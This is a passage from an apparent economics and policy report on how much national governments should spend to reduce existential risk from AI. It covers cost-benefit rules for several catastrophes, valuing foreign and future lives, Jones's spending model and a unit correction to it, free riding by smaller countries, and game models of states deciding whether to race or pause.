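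For the general rule, let w be the share of consumption that people would permanently give up to avert a catastrophe, and τ the share that averting it costs. Let η measure how quickly an extra dollar becomes more valuable as people get poorer. When η is above 1, Martin and Pindyck convert benefits and costs into changes in welfare:

B = (1 − w)^(1−η) − 1

K = (1 − τ)^(1−η) − 1

If the country is certain to avert catastrophe 1, it should also avert catastrophe 2 only if:

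B₂ ÷ K₂ > 1 + B₁

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis requires a project's benefit-cost ratio to be above 1. With η = 2, a first project worth 20% of consumption raises the ratio required of a second project to 1.25, while a first project worth 0.5% raises it only to 1.005 (own arithmetic).

Martin and Pindyck try this on seven potential catastrophes, not including AI, using figures they stress are rough. With η = 2, society should avert all but earthquakes and a climate catastrophe. With η = 4, it should avert the climate catastrophe but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes, even though the benefit of averting each of these would exceed the cost. Officials also can't choose by ranking benefit-cost ratios, because in another of Martin and Pindyck's examples the best single catastrophe to avert is not in the best combination.

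This only slightly weakens the case for spending $10 billion on AI research. The research would cost $1 billion a year, or 0.003% of American GDP, and the whole package about 0.13% (own arithmetic). Martin and Pindyck accept the ordinary test for projects that are small compared with the economy, as long as there aren't too many of them. But small projects can add up. If a country faces many identical threats, and averting each one is worth 2% of consumption and costs 1.5%, it should stop after averting 17 (with η = 2).

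The problem is much more serious for a ban on ASI that would cost several per cent of consumption, or for any plan to remove a catastrophic risk completely. *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2019) adds deaths to the model and estimates that people would pay at least 10% of annual consumption to avoid major pandemics. A ministry can't appraise a policy on that scale without considering which other catastrophes it plans to prevent.

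### Whether to count foreigners

The $646 billion leaves out non-Americans, who are about 96% of the people the package would protect. According to Dana (2010), in *Valuing Foreign Lives and Settlements*, traditional American practice ignores not only the harm to foreigners but also any distress that this harm causes Americans.

Dana thinks this is inconsistent. Cost-benefit analysis counts whatever people are willing to pay for, including fancy sneakers, so it should also count what Americans would pay to save foreigners' lives. His internet surveys suggested that Americans value foreign and American lives equally. He admits this doesn't prove that Americans would pay as much to save foreigners, since people answering a survey don't have to spend any money. But the results do make it hard to defend valuing foreigners' lives at zero.

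Even a small value matters, because there are so many foreigners. The table below uses a world population of 9 billion and the same American VSL, multiplied by a weight for foreigners (own arithmetic):

| Value of a foreign life compared with an American one | Benefit of a 0.1-point cut | Break-even for $10 billion of AI research |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $646bn | 1.5 in 100,000 |
| 1% | $816bn | 1.2 in 100,000 |
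| 10% | $2.3tn | 0.4 in 100,000 |
| 100% | $17.6tn | 0.06 in 100,000 |

A ministry should be clear about whose benefit the larger figures measure. If they include what its own citizens would pay to save foreigners, they still measure the benefit to the country. If they add what foreigners would pay to save themselves, they measure the benefit to the world, and a policy could pass a cost-benefit test while leaving the country's own citizens worse off.

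The best precedent for counting harm to foreigners is the social cost of carbon, a dollar estimate of the harm from one more ton of carbon dioxide. American agencies have used such estimates since 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025). Shulman and Thornley note that the Biden administration included harm to people outside the United States in its estimate, and that this changed the balance of costs and benefits for decisions such as limits on power plant emissions. The reasoning applies equally well to AI, because the risk from AI also crosses borders.

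The Biden administration also rewrote Circular A-4, the government's general manual for cost-benefit analysis. The November 2023 edition set a default discount rate of 2% and recommended a global point of view, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*.

American policy has since reversed. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the budget office to bring back the 2003 edition of the circular, which tells agencies to focus on American citizens and residents and to report effects abroad separately. In May 2025 the White House's *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154 Entitled Unleashing American Energy* (2025) told agencies to consider greenhouse gas emissions only where the law plainly requires it. Under the memo, agencies are expected to put a money value on emissions in "few to none" of their decisions and, Argus Media reports, to count only domestic effects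 when they do. *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon* (Chemnick, 2025) reports that the memo also ended the use of the Biden administration's figure of $190 a ton.

The May memo applies only to greenhouse gases, but the circular is general and so covers AI. An American official who wanted to fund AI safety today would therefore do best to use the domestic calculation with a 7% discount rate and mention foreign lives separately.

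### What future generations add

Extinction would also prevent everyone who might have lived later from existing. Longtermists, who are particularly concerned with the long-term future, often treat this loss as the main reason to prevent extinction. Shulman and Thornley are sympathetic to longtermism but deliberately leave this argument out of their case for government spending.

Many people don't accept that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed. The argument would also justify far too much spending. Suppose that extinction would prevent a trillion future lives, and that a government valued each at $7 million without discounting. Cutting the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would then be worth $7,000 trillion, or about 226 times American GDP (own arithmetic). Shulman and Thornley think that a government which took such figures seriously would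 have to cut pensions and medical care to pay for tiny reductions in risk, and that voters wouldn't accept this.

Ordinary discounting has the opposite effect. At 3% a year, a life saved in 200 years is worth only about $19,000 today (own arithmetic). So a ministry's answer would depend mostly on whether it discounted distant lives, which philosophers and economists have long debated.

The American case for the package doesn't depend on settling this. Shulman and Thornley calculate that about 80% of the American life-years saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035 would go to people already alive in 2025. Counting only those people reduces the benefit to $517 billion, still more than $400 billion.

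Shulman and Thornley do count future generations indirectly, through what living citizens would pay to protect them, much as Dana proposes for foreigners. People's views on how bad extinction would be seem fairly easy to change. In one survey they cite, the share who thought extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction rose from 23% to 50% when the researchers prompted people to consider the long-term consequences. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year each to protect future generations, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year. Shulman and Thornley would spend it mainly on refuges where a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild. Refuges make more sense for a pandemic than for an ASI that could search for the survivors.

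## How much a country should spend, and why its size matters

Jones models how much the United States should spend on reducing existential risk from AI. He doesn't consider smaller countries, but his model extends to them with a few more steps.

### The choice between consumption and safety

In Jones's model, a typical American divides the next ten years' income between consumption and AI safety. AI then either kills everyone or doesn't, and if it doesn't, people enjoy the rest of their lives. Spending more on safety leaves less to consume during the decade but improves the chance of living beyond it. The best amount to spend on safety is the one at which the last dollar is worth as much spent on safety as on consumption.

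The chance of extinction depends on spending like this:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

Each of N people spends x, so total spending is Nx. The first term is the risk that spending cannremove. The second is the removable risk, which shrinks as spending rises, and α measures how quickly. Jones calculates α from ξ, the share of the removable risk that would disappear if the country spent a whole year's GDP on safety (αN = −T × ln(1 − ξ), or 6.93 at baseline).

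| Parameter | Meaning | Baseline | Range in simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ₀ | Chance of extinction with no safety spending | 1% | 0–2% |
| φ | Share of that risk that money can remove | 50% | 0–100% |
| ξ | Share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would remove | 50% | 0–99% |
| T | Years until the risk arrives | 10 | 5–20 |
| Value of a life | What the average American's remaining life is worth | $10m | $5m–$15m |
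| θ | How quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer | 2 | Fixed |
| β | Weight on the future | 0.99 for each year | Fixed |
| W_F | Value of future generations | 0 | Fixed |

In the baseline case, the risk is 1% if the country spends nothing and 0.5% if it spends an infinite amount. Spending one year's GDP over the decade removes half of that difference, leaving a risk of 0.75%. Spending a second year's GDP would lower the risk to 0.625% (own arithmetic).

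Average American consumption is about $56,000 a year, so a life valued at $10 million is worth roughly 180 years of consumption. Jones reduces this to about 120 years because he discounts the future slightly and because a 40-year-old will have only 30 years left when the risk arrives.

### Results for the United States

| Assumptions | Best share of GDP to spend each year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
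| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Half the risk (0.5%) | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Twice the risk (2%) | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| Future generations count as one more population | 29.5% | 0.56% |

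When spending is more effective, the best amount to spend can be lower. If spending a year's GDP would remove 80% of the removable risk instead of 50%, the best share of GDP to spend falls from 15.8% to 12.5%, because less money is needed to reduce the risk.

Jones then ran 10 million simulations with values drawn from the ranges above. The best share of GDP to spend averages 8.1%, but it is zero in 33.1% of the simulations. When he allows risks of up to 10%, the average rises to 20.7% and the proportion of simulations where the best share is zero falls to 12.8%. The average is not a good guide to what a ministry should spend, because it combines cases where the money works with cases where it is useless, and the frequency of each depends on ranges that Jones chose without much evidence. Jones ended a talk in July 2025 by asking what evidence there is that such spending works.

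He also derives a condition for spending nothing:

ξT × willingness to pay < 1

Willingness to pay is what people would give to remove all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. At baseline, it is 0.5 × 1% × 120 = 0.6. The left side is therefore 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, well above 1. If the risk were only 0.1%, the left side would be 0.3, so the United States should spend nothing.

To make such large sums believable, Jones points out that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP during COVID-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. The economist Judith Chevalier doubts the comparison in *Existential AI risk* (2025). She observes that people who stayed at home mostly protected themselves, and that a government that pays for vaccines can give them to its own citizens first. A country can't keep the benefits of preventing extinction to itself.

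### Checking the results in dollars

The published shares look much too high for a 1% risk. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years' income, or about $134,000 per American at $85,000 a year. This cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million a life (own arithmetic). The cost also exceeds the benefit in a simpler example, from slides that Jones presented in August 2025. Each person pays a year's GDP per person, $85,000, to cut the risk from 1% to 0.75%, which is worth $25,000.

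The likely cause is that Jones measures spending as a share of ten years' GDP but the value of a life in single years of consumption, which makes lives count for ten times too much. With both in single years, the left side of his condition is ξ × willingness to pay, or 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. He also uses ξ to approximate −ln(1 − ξ), which is 0.693 at baseline, and the exact value gives 0.42 instead (own arithmetic). The first dollar of safety spending therefore brings the United States 42 cents of benefit, so at baseline even the United States should spend nothing.

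The shares of GDP that Jones published would be about right if the risk were ten times as high. If the risk over the decade is 10%, the first dollar spent returns $4.16 and the best share to spend is 15.8% of GDP. If the risk is 5%, the best share is 8.3% (own arithmetic). The median answer in AI Impacts' latest survey was 10%, but that question had no end date, and Ord's figures imply only about 1% a decade. The simulations are harder to correct because the number of years varies, but their average is also too high for risks of 0–2%.

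Jones's valuation of a 1% risk at more than a year's income still holds, but his baseline assumes that safety spending is very ineffective, with a whole year's GDP reducing the risk by only a quarter of a percentage point. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) says it is easy to justify spending $100 billion, about a third of 1% of American GDP. That may well be true, but only if the spending reduces risk more effectively than his baseline assumes.

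Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also find a very high willingness to pay. In their model, a planner choosing for society as a whole would pay at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid doom, even at the very low probability given by the AI researcher Yann LeCun. But they assume the payment removes the risk completely, so their result is an upper limit on what safety is worth. A government still has to know how much risk a given budget would remove.

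### What changes for a smaller country

Suppose that a country acts alone and that its GDP is g times American GDP. Two assumptions make it possible to adapt Jones's condition. VSL rises in proportion to income, so a life is worth 120 years' income everywhere. And a dollar buys the same cut in world risk whoever spends it. The derivation then takes three steps (own arithmetic):

1. The country's GDP buys g times as much safety as American GDP. The first 1% of GDP therefore cuts the risk by g times as much, and ξT becomes g × ξT.
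2. Willingness to pay is still 0.6 years of GDP, because the value of the country's lives and its GDP shrink together.
3. The country should therefore spend nothing if g × ξT × willingness to pay < 1.

With Jones's published baseline, this condition becomes 3g < 1, so a country with less than a third of American GDP should spend nothing. Without his approximation, it becomes 4.2g < 1, which lowers the threshold to 24% of American GDP. The threshold is therefore between $7 trillion and $10 trillion. Because of the mismatch of units, these figures apply to a risk of 10%. At a risk of 1%, a country would need 2.4 times the GDP of the United States before it should spend anything.

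Britain's GDP is $4 trillion, so its citizens' lives are worth $480 trillion (120 × 4). If the risk is 10% and half of it is removable, the first $1 billion cuts it by 0.05 × 0.693 ÷ 31,000, or about 1.1 in a million. That is worth about $540 million to Britain, or 54 cents per dollar spent. As a check, 4.16 × 4/31 gives the same result. The table repeats the calculation for the other countries, using the International Monetary Fund's estimate of world GDP, about $117 trillion (all own arithmetic).

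| | GDP compared with the United States | Benefit of the first dollar, 1% risk | Benefit of the first dollar, 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 100% | $0.42 | $4.16 |
| China | 61% | $0.25 | $2.55 |
| United Kingdom | 13% | $0.05 | $0.54 |
| Netherlands | 4% | $0.02 | $0.17 |
| Singapore | 2% | $0.01 | $0.08 |
| World | 377% | $1.57 | $15.70 |

If the risk is 10%, only the United States and China should spend anything for their own citizens' sake. If it is 1%, no country should, although the world as a whole would gain $1.57 from the first dollar spent.

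The assumption that VSL is proportional to income seems reasonable for rich countries. Chevalier reports that European VSL estimates and European GDP per head are both about half the American figures. But VSL may rise more slowly than income. The economist Danial Lashkari puts its income elasticity at about 0.5 to 1 in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, slides dated 2023 although they discuss Jones's 2025 model. At 0.5, halving income reduces VSL by only 29%. China has about 4.2 times as many people as the United States and about 14% of its income per head, so China's VSL would be 38% of the American one. A cut in the risk would then be worth 1.6 times as much to China as to the United States (4.2 × 0.38, own arithmetic). A lower elasticity would hardly change the result for Singapore, which is already about as rich per head as the United States.

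### Why small budgets can still pass

Small countries fail this test largely because Jones's curve is shallow even at the start, where exponential curves are steepest. Jones sets the slope by guessing what $31 trillion would achieve. At a 1% risk, the first $10 billion cuts the risk by only 0.1 in 100,000, far less than the 1.5 in 100,000 the same sum needed to break even in the calculation based on Shulman and Thornley's method.

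There are good reasons to expect the first few billion dollars to do much better. A sensible funder starts with the best projects and the most capable researchers, and at under $100 million a year, Shulman and Thornley's figure for current spending, plenty of good projects may still lack money. A curve with a square root in it allows for this:

share of the removable risk that remains = 0.5^√(X ÷ G)

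X is total spending over the decade and G is one year's American GDP. Spending a year's GDP still removes half of the removable risk, as in Jones's baseline, but the first $10 billion now cuts the risk by about 6 in 100,000, 55 times as much as before (own arithmetic).

To find the best budget, a country compares the value of the cut with its cost. For small budgets, the value is approximately:

120 × GDP × 0.005 × 0.693 × √(X ÷ G) = 0.416 × GDP × √(X ÷ G)

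The last dollar spent brings exactly a dollar of benefit when √(X ÷ G) = 0.208g, so the best budget is X = 0.043 × g² × G. A country with half the GDP of another should therefore spend a quarter as much. The formula slightly overstates the budgets of large countries, so the figures below use the full curve and assume a 1% risk and no spending by anyone else (own arithmetic).

| | Best budget over ten years | Share of GDP | Cut in risk | Value to the country |
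|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $1.0tn | 0.34% | 60 in 100,000 | $2.2tn |
| China | $430bn | 0.23% | 39 in 100,000 | $890bn |
| United Kingdom | $22bn | 0.05% | 9 in 100,000 | $43bn |
| Netherlands | $2.3bn | 0.02% | 3 in 100,000 | $4.7bn |
| Singapore | $0.5bn | 0.01% | 1.4 in 100,000 | $1.0bn |

All five countries now spend something, even at a level of risk where the best budget for each was zero under the exponential curve. The American budget is close to Jones's $100 billion a year, but this is a coincidence.

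Nobody has measured the square-root curve either, and its shape implies that every country should spend something, because it makes the first dollar infinitely productive. Jones's paper also contains a rough formula that is even more favorable to small countries. It assumes that 1% more spending always cuts the risk by 0.01% of its current level. Every country acting alone should then spend the same share of its GDP, whatever its size. That share is 0.01 × 1% × 12 = 0.12%, where 0.01 is the effect of spending on risk, 1% is the risk, and 12 is the value of a life in decades of income. For Singapore, that would be about $720 million a year (own arithmetic).

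So Singapore's best budget is zero, $50 million a year or $720 million a year, depending on which of three guesses about the curve is right. The Singaporean government would do better to assess a specific programme. A programme that costs $500 million over the decade must cut the risk by at least 0.7 in 100,000 to be worthwhile for Singaporeans (500 million ÷ (120 × 600 billion), own arithmetic). Officials can at least debate whether a particular group of researchers could do that.

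### Free riding in numbers

So far, each country has acted as if nobody else were spending. To include others, let total spending be Nx + Z, where Z is what other countries spend:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−α(Nx + Z))

Suppose that other countries spend the equivalent of one year's American GDP over the decade, an average of 10% of that GDP a year, and remove half of the removable risk. The United States then faces the same choice as in Jones's half-risk case, and its best level of spending falls from 15.8% to 8.3% of GDP. Since the United States cuts its spending by 7.5 points, the 10 points spent by other countries raise the total by only 2.5 points (own arithmetic).

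Small countries have an even stronger reason to cut back when others spend. On the square-root curve, Britain should spend enough to bring the world total to $22 billion over the decade. If others spend $10 billion, it should add $12 billion, and if they spend $22 billion or more, it should add nothing. Current spending of $100 million a year, or $1 billion over the decade, would be enough to reduce Singapore's budget to zero and the Dutch budget from $2.3 billion to $1.3 billion (own arithmetic).

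If the United States spends its full $1 trillion, the other four countries should spend nothing. At that point, another dollar is worth $1 to Americans, 61 cents to the Chinese, 13 cents to the British, 4 cents to the Dutch and 2 cents to Singaporeans, but $3.77 to the world as a whole. The largest country would therefore pay the full amount, which would be only about a ninth of the roughly $9 trillion that would be best for the world (own arithmetic).

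This assumes that every country funds the same kind of work. If Singapore funds research that nobody else is doing, American spending does much less to make that research redundant.

Spending on asteroids partly fits this pattern. Chevalier estimates that the United States spent about $3 billion, on a generous count, to reduce the chance of an asteroid wiping out its population over ten years by 1.2 in 100,000. With 340 million Americans, that implies a value of about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses. Chevalier calculates that Europe spends about half as much per head, and most other countries spend almost nothing.

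Free riding can't fully explain this, because American spending falls far short even when the comparison counts only American lives. Chevalier suggests that people may find extinction less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, or may struggle to judge very small probabilities. Her estimate also depends on a guess that NASA's work has halved the risk. But if governments do value cuts in extinction risk at a tenth of the usual rate, the first dollar of AI spending brings the United States only 42 cents of benefit, even at a 10% risk (own arithmetic).

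### What the model leaves out

Jones's model assumes that a dollar has the same effect whichever country spends it, and it leaves out regulation. But a country that hosts frontier developers can require them to change their systems, and the Netherlands can refuse an export licence. Measures like these can cut the risk by far more per dollar than a general safety budget. At a 10% risk, the first dollar Britain spends returns 54 cents to it, so a British measure would have to be 1.9 times as effective as Jones's baseline to be worth its cost. A Dutch measure would have to be 5.7 times as effective and a Singaporean one 12 times (own arithmetic). That would be hard for a research grant to achieve, but perhaps not for a well-chosen export restriction, though the Dutch would have to count lost sales as part of its cost.

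Lashkari questions whether a country can choose its safety spending separately from how intensively it develops AI, since most proposals for reducing the risk also affect development. If a rule delays a useful medical system by a year, the safety budget does not include the harm to patients who have to wait for it.

The model also leaves out any race between developers, so no company in it speeds up because a rival has slowed down. Jones told Stanford GSB that the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each has a reason to carry on even though all would be better off if they slowed down together.

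## How other countries respond to one that acts alone

A country that restricts AI or spends more on safety changes what other countries want to do. They may copy it, leave the work to it, take in the companies that move out, or try to overtake it. The response multiplier sums up these reactions in one number. It is the change in risk that other countries' reactions cause, as a fraction of the direct effect of the first country's action:

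total cut in risk = direct cut × (1 + response multiplier)

A multiplier of +0.5 means that other countries' reactions increase the first country's cut in risk by half, and −0.5 means that they undo half of it. If the multiplier is below −1, the reactions add more risk than the first country removed, so its action has made the world more dangerous.

Take the American law from earlier, which directly cuts the global risk by 10% (0.50 × 0.20) before anybody reacts. Suppose that the United States and China each account for half of the risk (own arithmetic from assumed figures):

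| Reaction | Example | Effect on global risk | Part of the multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relocation | A quarter of American frontier development moves abroad | +2.5% | −0.25 |
| Free riding | Other governments cancel research that was cutting the risk by 1% | +1% | −0.1 |
| Imitation | China passes a law half as effective | −5% | +0.5 |
| Racing | Chinese developers hurry to overtake and become 10% riskier | +5% | −0.5 |

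If relocation and free riding happen, the multiplier is +0.15 when China copies the American law and −0.85 when it races instead. If the global risk is 10%, the law cuts it by 1.15 percentage points in the first case and 0.15 in the second.

In *Free trade and global warming*, Copeland and Taylor (2005) similarly split a country's response to other countries' emission cuts into free riding, relocation (which they call carbon leakage) and an income effect. The income effect arises because countries want more environmental protection as they get richer. A country that gained AI companies from the United States might likewise become more willing to pay for safety, which would offset a little of the harm from relocation.

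In Jones's model, when other countries spent the equivalent of 10% of American GDP a year, the United States spent 7.5 percentage points less. The risk therefore fell by 0.027 percentage points instead of 0.084, a multiplier of −0.68 for free riding alone (own arithmetic). If other countries reacted that strongly, the $10 billion of AI research that had to cut the risk by 1.5 in 100,000 to break even would need to cut it directly by 4.7 in 100,000 (1.5 ÷ 0.32).

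### Why others may do less

The standard warning against acting alone comes from environmental economics. Hoel (1991), in *Global environmental problems*, studied a country that cuts a shared pollutant by more than its narrow self-interest requires. Every other country cuts its own emissions until cutting another tonne would cost more than the benefit to itself. When the first country cuts more, each additional tonne does less harm, so the others cut less.

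Brandt (2003), in *Unilateral actions*, gives a formula for the size of this reaction. Let b be how quickly the benefit of an extra unit of effort falls as total effort rises, and c how quickly an extra unit becomes more expensive for the country making it. With two countries:

change in the other country's effort for each extra unit = −b ÷ (b + c)

If b is 1 and c is 3, the other country undoes a quarter of the extra effort. If both are 1, it undoes half (own arithmetic). The other country always undoes some of the extra effort but never all of it, so total pollution still falls, but by less than the first country's cut. A laboratory test in *Unilateral Emissions Abatement* (2004) found changes in effort and profit that mostly matched Hoel's predictions, though some were not statistically significant.

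One country's action on AI can make similar action by another less useful, and how much depends on the measure. The effect is large for research, where the outcome depends on the best single effort. It is close to zero for a rule that makes one country's own developers safer, since a British rule doesn't make a Singaporean one any less useful. Hoel's result is therefore a better argument against duplicating research than against regulation.

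Hoel also found that if countries later bargain over a joint agreement, an early cut by one of them can leave total emissions higher than if it had waited. A government that is going to cut anyway has nothing left to offer in exchange, and the others lose less if the talks fail. *Unilateral Participation*, by the United Nations' climate science panel (IPCC), lists related studies, including one in which a country gains bargaining power by polluting more before the talks begin. A government could do something similar with AI by subsidising a giant data centre so that it could offer to close it in negotiations.

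A ministry that expects serious negotiations soon should consider what it would give away by acting alone. This objection is much weaker if there is no prospect of talks.

### When others follow

Economists also have an explanation of why a good example might work. In *Toward an Economic Theory of Leadership*, Hermalin (1998) asks why rational people would follow a leader who has reasons to mislead them. Suppose that one member of a team knows whether a project is worth the effort. She gains from her colleagues' work, so she would tell them it was worthwhile even if it wasn't, and they have no reason to believe her. But if they see her work hard on it first, her effort is evidence that the project is worthwhile.

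Brandt applies this to countries. Suppose two governments each value their own strict testing regime at $2 billion, and gain another $2 billion if the other adopts one. Both think a regime is equally likely to cost $1 billion or $5 billion. The expected cost of $3 billion exceeds the $2 billion that each would gain from its own regime, so neither goes ahead. One government then investigates, learns that the cost is $1 billion, and adopts the regime. The other can infer the lower cost, because nobody would have paid $5 billion for a total gain of $4 billion, so it adopts the regime too (own arithmetic from assumed figures).

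Leading by example depends on costs being similar in both countries, on the leader knowing something the follower doesn't, and on the action being too expensive to fake. Hoel's pessimism applies when everybody already has the same information and one country's effort replaces another's. Other governments could learn something new from a British rule that followed early tests of an unreleased model, particularly if the rule cost British companies a lot. They would learn nothing from a ban on ASI in a country with no developers, because the ban would cost that country nothing.

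A sudden halt by one country could also lead a rival to speed up. If Washington stopped a training run, Beijing might conclude that artificial superintelligence is close, rather than that it is dangerous.

Brandt identifies another problem, similar to the winner's curse in auctions. The country that acts first tends to be the one most optimistic that others will follow. Suppose that five governments estimate the response multiplier at −0.4, −0.1, 0, +0.2 and +0.6, and that acting is worthwhile only if the multiplier is above +0.5. The most optimistic government acts, although the average estimate is only +0.06 (own arithmetic from assumed figures). A government that is alone in expecting others to follow should probably lower its estimate.

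### A model of two states deciding whether to pause

If a country bans superintelligence, the reaction that matters most is whether a rival races to build it. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model this in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* as a game between a frontrunner and a laggard, each of which either races or pauses. They argue that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest. Their preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

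| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| Δ | The frontrunner's lead in capability; 0 means the two are level | 0.2 |
| σ | Technological uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build ASI | 0.2 |
| W | The winner's advantage; 0 means the loser loses nothing, 1 means the winner takes everything | 1 |
| C | The cost of losing control of ASI, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1 | Varies |
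| s | The chance that a winner who raced keeps control | 0.85 |

In this model, a state's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − W if its rival wins safely, and −C if whichever state wins loses control of its AI. A winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing control, and a winner that paused has none. When W and C are both 1, a safe defeat is halfway between a safe victory and a loss of control.

If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner's chance of winning is:

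P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

Racing against a paused rival improves a state's chances by an amount that depends on B = (1 − s) ÷ σ. The frontrunner should pause, even if the laggard races, when:

C ≥ [sW ÷ (1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × (1 − P) − 1

If the laggard pauses, the frontrunner should pause too when:

C ≥ [W ÷ (1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × (1 − P) − 1

The laggard's thresholds are the same with P in place of 1 − P.

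With the values in the table, the calculation for the frontrunner takes three steps (own arithmetic):

1. Its chance of winning is P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−1)) = 0.731, so 1 − P is 0.269.
2. The boost from racing is B = 0.15 ÷ 0.2 = 0.75, and e^0.75 = 2.117.
3. It should pause even if the laggard races when C is at least (0.85 ÷ 0.15) × 1.117 × 0.269 − 1 = 0.70.

The frontrunner should pause alone even if it thinks losing control is somewhat less bad than winning is good, with both measured against a safe defeat. For the laggard to pause, it must think losing control is at least 3.63 times as bad as winning is good if its rival is racing, or 1.57 times if its rival has paused.

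These thresholds produce the four outcomes that Roussel and colleagues describe. The last column repeats the calculation for two states that are level (own arithmetic):

| Outcome | What the states do | C when one leads (Δ = 0.2) | C when they are level (Δ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 0.70 | Below 0.76 |
| Subversion | The frontrunner pauses and the laggard races | 0.70 to 1.57 | Never |
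| Trust | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects | Never | 0.76 to 2.16 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 1.57 | Above 2.16 |

The model also gives a response multiplier. If both states race, the risk is 15%. If the frontrunner pauses alone, the laggard's chance of winning rises from 27% to 44%, but the risk falls by 8.4 points to 6.6% (0.44 × 0.15). Under Subversion, the laggard keeps racing, so the multiplier is zero. Under Safe Harmony, the laggard also pauses, which removes the remaining 6.6 points and makes the multiplier +0.78 (own arithmetic).

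Here, restraint by one state makes the other more willing to restrain itself, which is the reverse of Hoel's result. A state that pauses while its rival races gives up much of its chance of winning and still faces the risk of an accident by the rival. Once the rival has paused, racing would bring back the risk of an accident.

Greater certainty that ASI is possible makes a pause harder. With σ at 0.1 and neither state ahead, the threshold for pausing alone rises from 2.16 to 8.86. A smaller advantage for the winner makes a pause easier. In the example where one state leads, lowering W from 1 to 0.7 reduces the frontrunner's threshold from 0.70 to 0.19 (own arithmetic).

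### What the model gets wrong

The fixed 15% is the weakest part of the model. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys of how likely researchers think very bad outcomes from AI are, but those surveys didn't ask about the extra risk from racing. Worse, 1 − s does two jobs in the formulas. It is both the chance of catastrophe and the source of the speed advantage, so a more dangerous race is automatically a faster one. The table shows how much this matters for the frontrunner in the example (own arithmetic):

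| Risk from racing | C needed to pause alone, with Roussel and colleagues' formula | C needed if the speed advantage stays at B = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.45 | 4.71 |
| 15% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 30% | 1.18 | It always pauses |

In the middle column, the frontrunner becomes less willing to pause as racing becomes more dangerous, which is absurd as advice to a government. The result in the last column is sensible, but depends heavily on a risk that nobody has measured.

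The model also uses "pause" oddly, to mean developing ASI with maximum safety, so a state that pauses can still win. If two states both pause, they still get a safe ASI between them. Under an actual ban nobody would get one, so the model understates what states would give up under a ban.

Roussel and colleagues argue that two players are enough because computing power and talent are so concentrated. That seems reasonable for now, but they expect that adding players would make pausing rational less often. Even if both leaders paused, a third developer with a 10% chance of getting to ASI by racing would leave a risk of 1.5% (0.10 × 0.15, own arithmetic from assumed figures). The model also treats each state as a single decision-maker, although an American president faces elections and companies that want to keep developing AI. The game ends when one player wins, but in reality the loser could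 build its own ASI later and lose control of it.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control, which would raise C in practice. Their evidence includes opinion polls, the Bletchley summit and the 2023 American executive order, which has since been repealed and is a poor guide to future American policy.

The British, Dutch and Singaporean governments can't use these thresholds directly, because the only players in this game are Washington and Beijing. They could still try to change the game, for example by helping the two players each find out what the other is doing.

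### The case for staying ahead

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the danger of misalignment was a reason for the United States to compete fiercely, because "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". He thought it could use part of that lead for safety work at the critical moment, then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. With an 18-month lead, for instance, it could stop for six months and still be a year ahead.

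The model partly supports him. A lead of 0.2 lowers the frontrunner's threshold for pausing alone from 2.16 to 0.70, so a country that is ahead can more easily be careful. But the same lead raises the laggard's threshold from 2.16 to 3.63, so China would be less likely to hold back if the United States pulled ahead.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, attack the argument on its own assumptions, which are that ASI would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. If so, China would see an American project as a threat to its survival and might attack it. They see three ways for the United States to avoid this:

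- China doesn't realise how important ASI is. But then China isn't racing, and the United States has no reason to race either.
- The United States keeps its progress secret. But an ASI project would probably be too big to hide.
- China thinks it can win. But then the race is close, and the lead that was supposed to pay for safety doesn't exist.

If China can steal American research, it keeps up with the United States, and if it can't, it has more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman add that ASI would give a decisive advantage only if its abilities improved extremely fast, which is also when developers would find it hardest to control. Even a controlled ASI could give a few Americans enough power to end democracy at home.

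They think the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let p be the chance that the other side holds back. Holding back is then better if 10p > 2p + (1 − p), so a country needs to be only about 11% confident that its rival will hold back. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, the country would need to be 50% confident. If it were worth less than 2, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma (own arithmetic).

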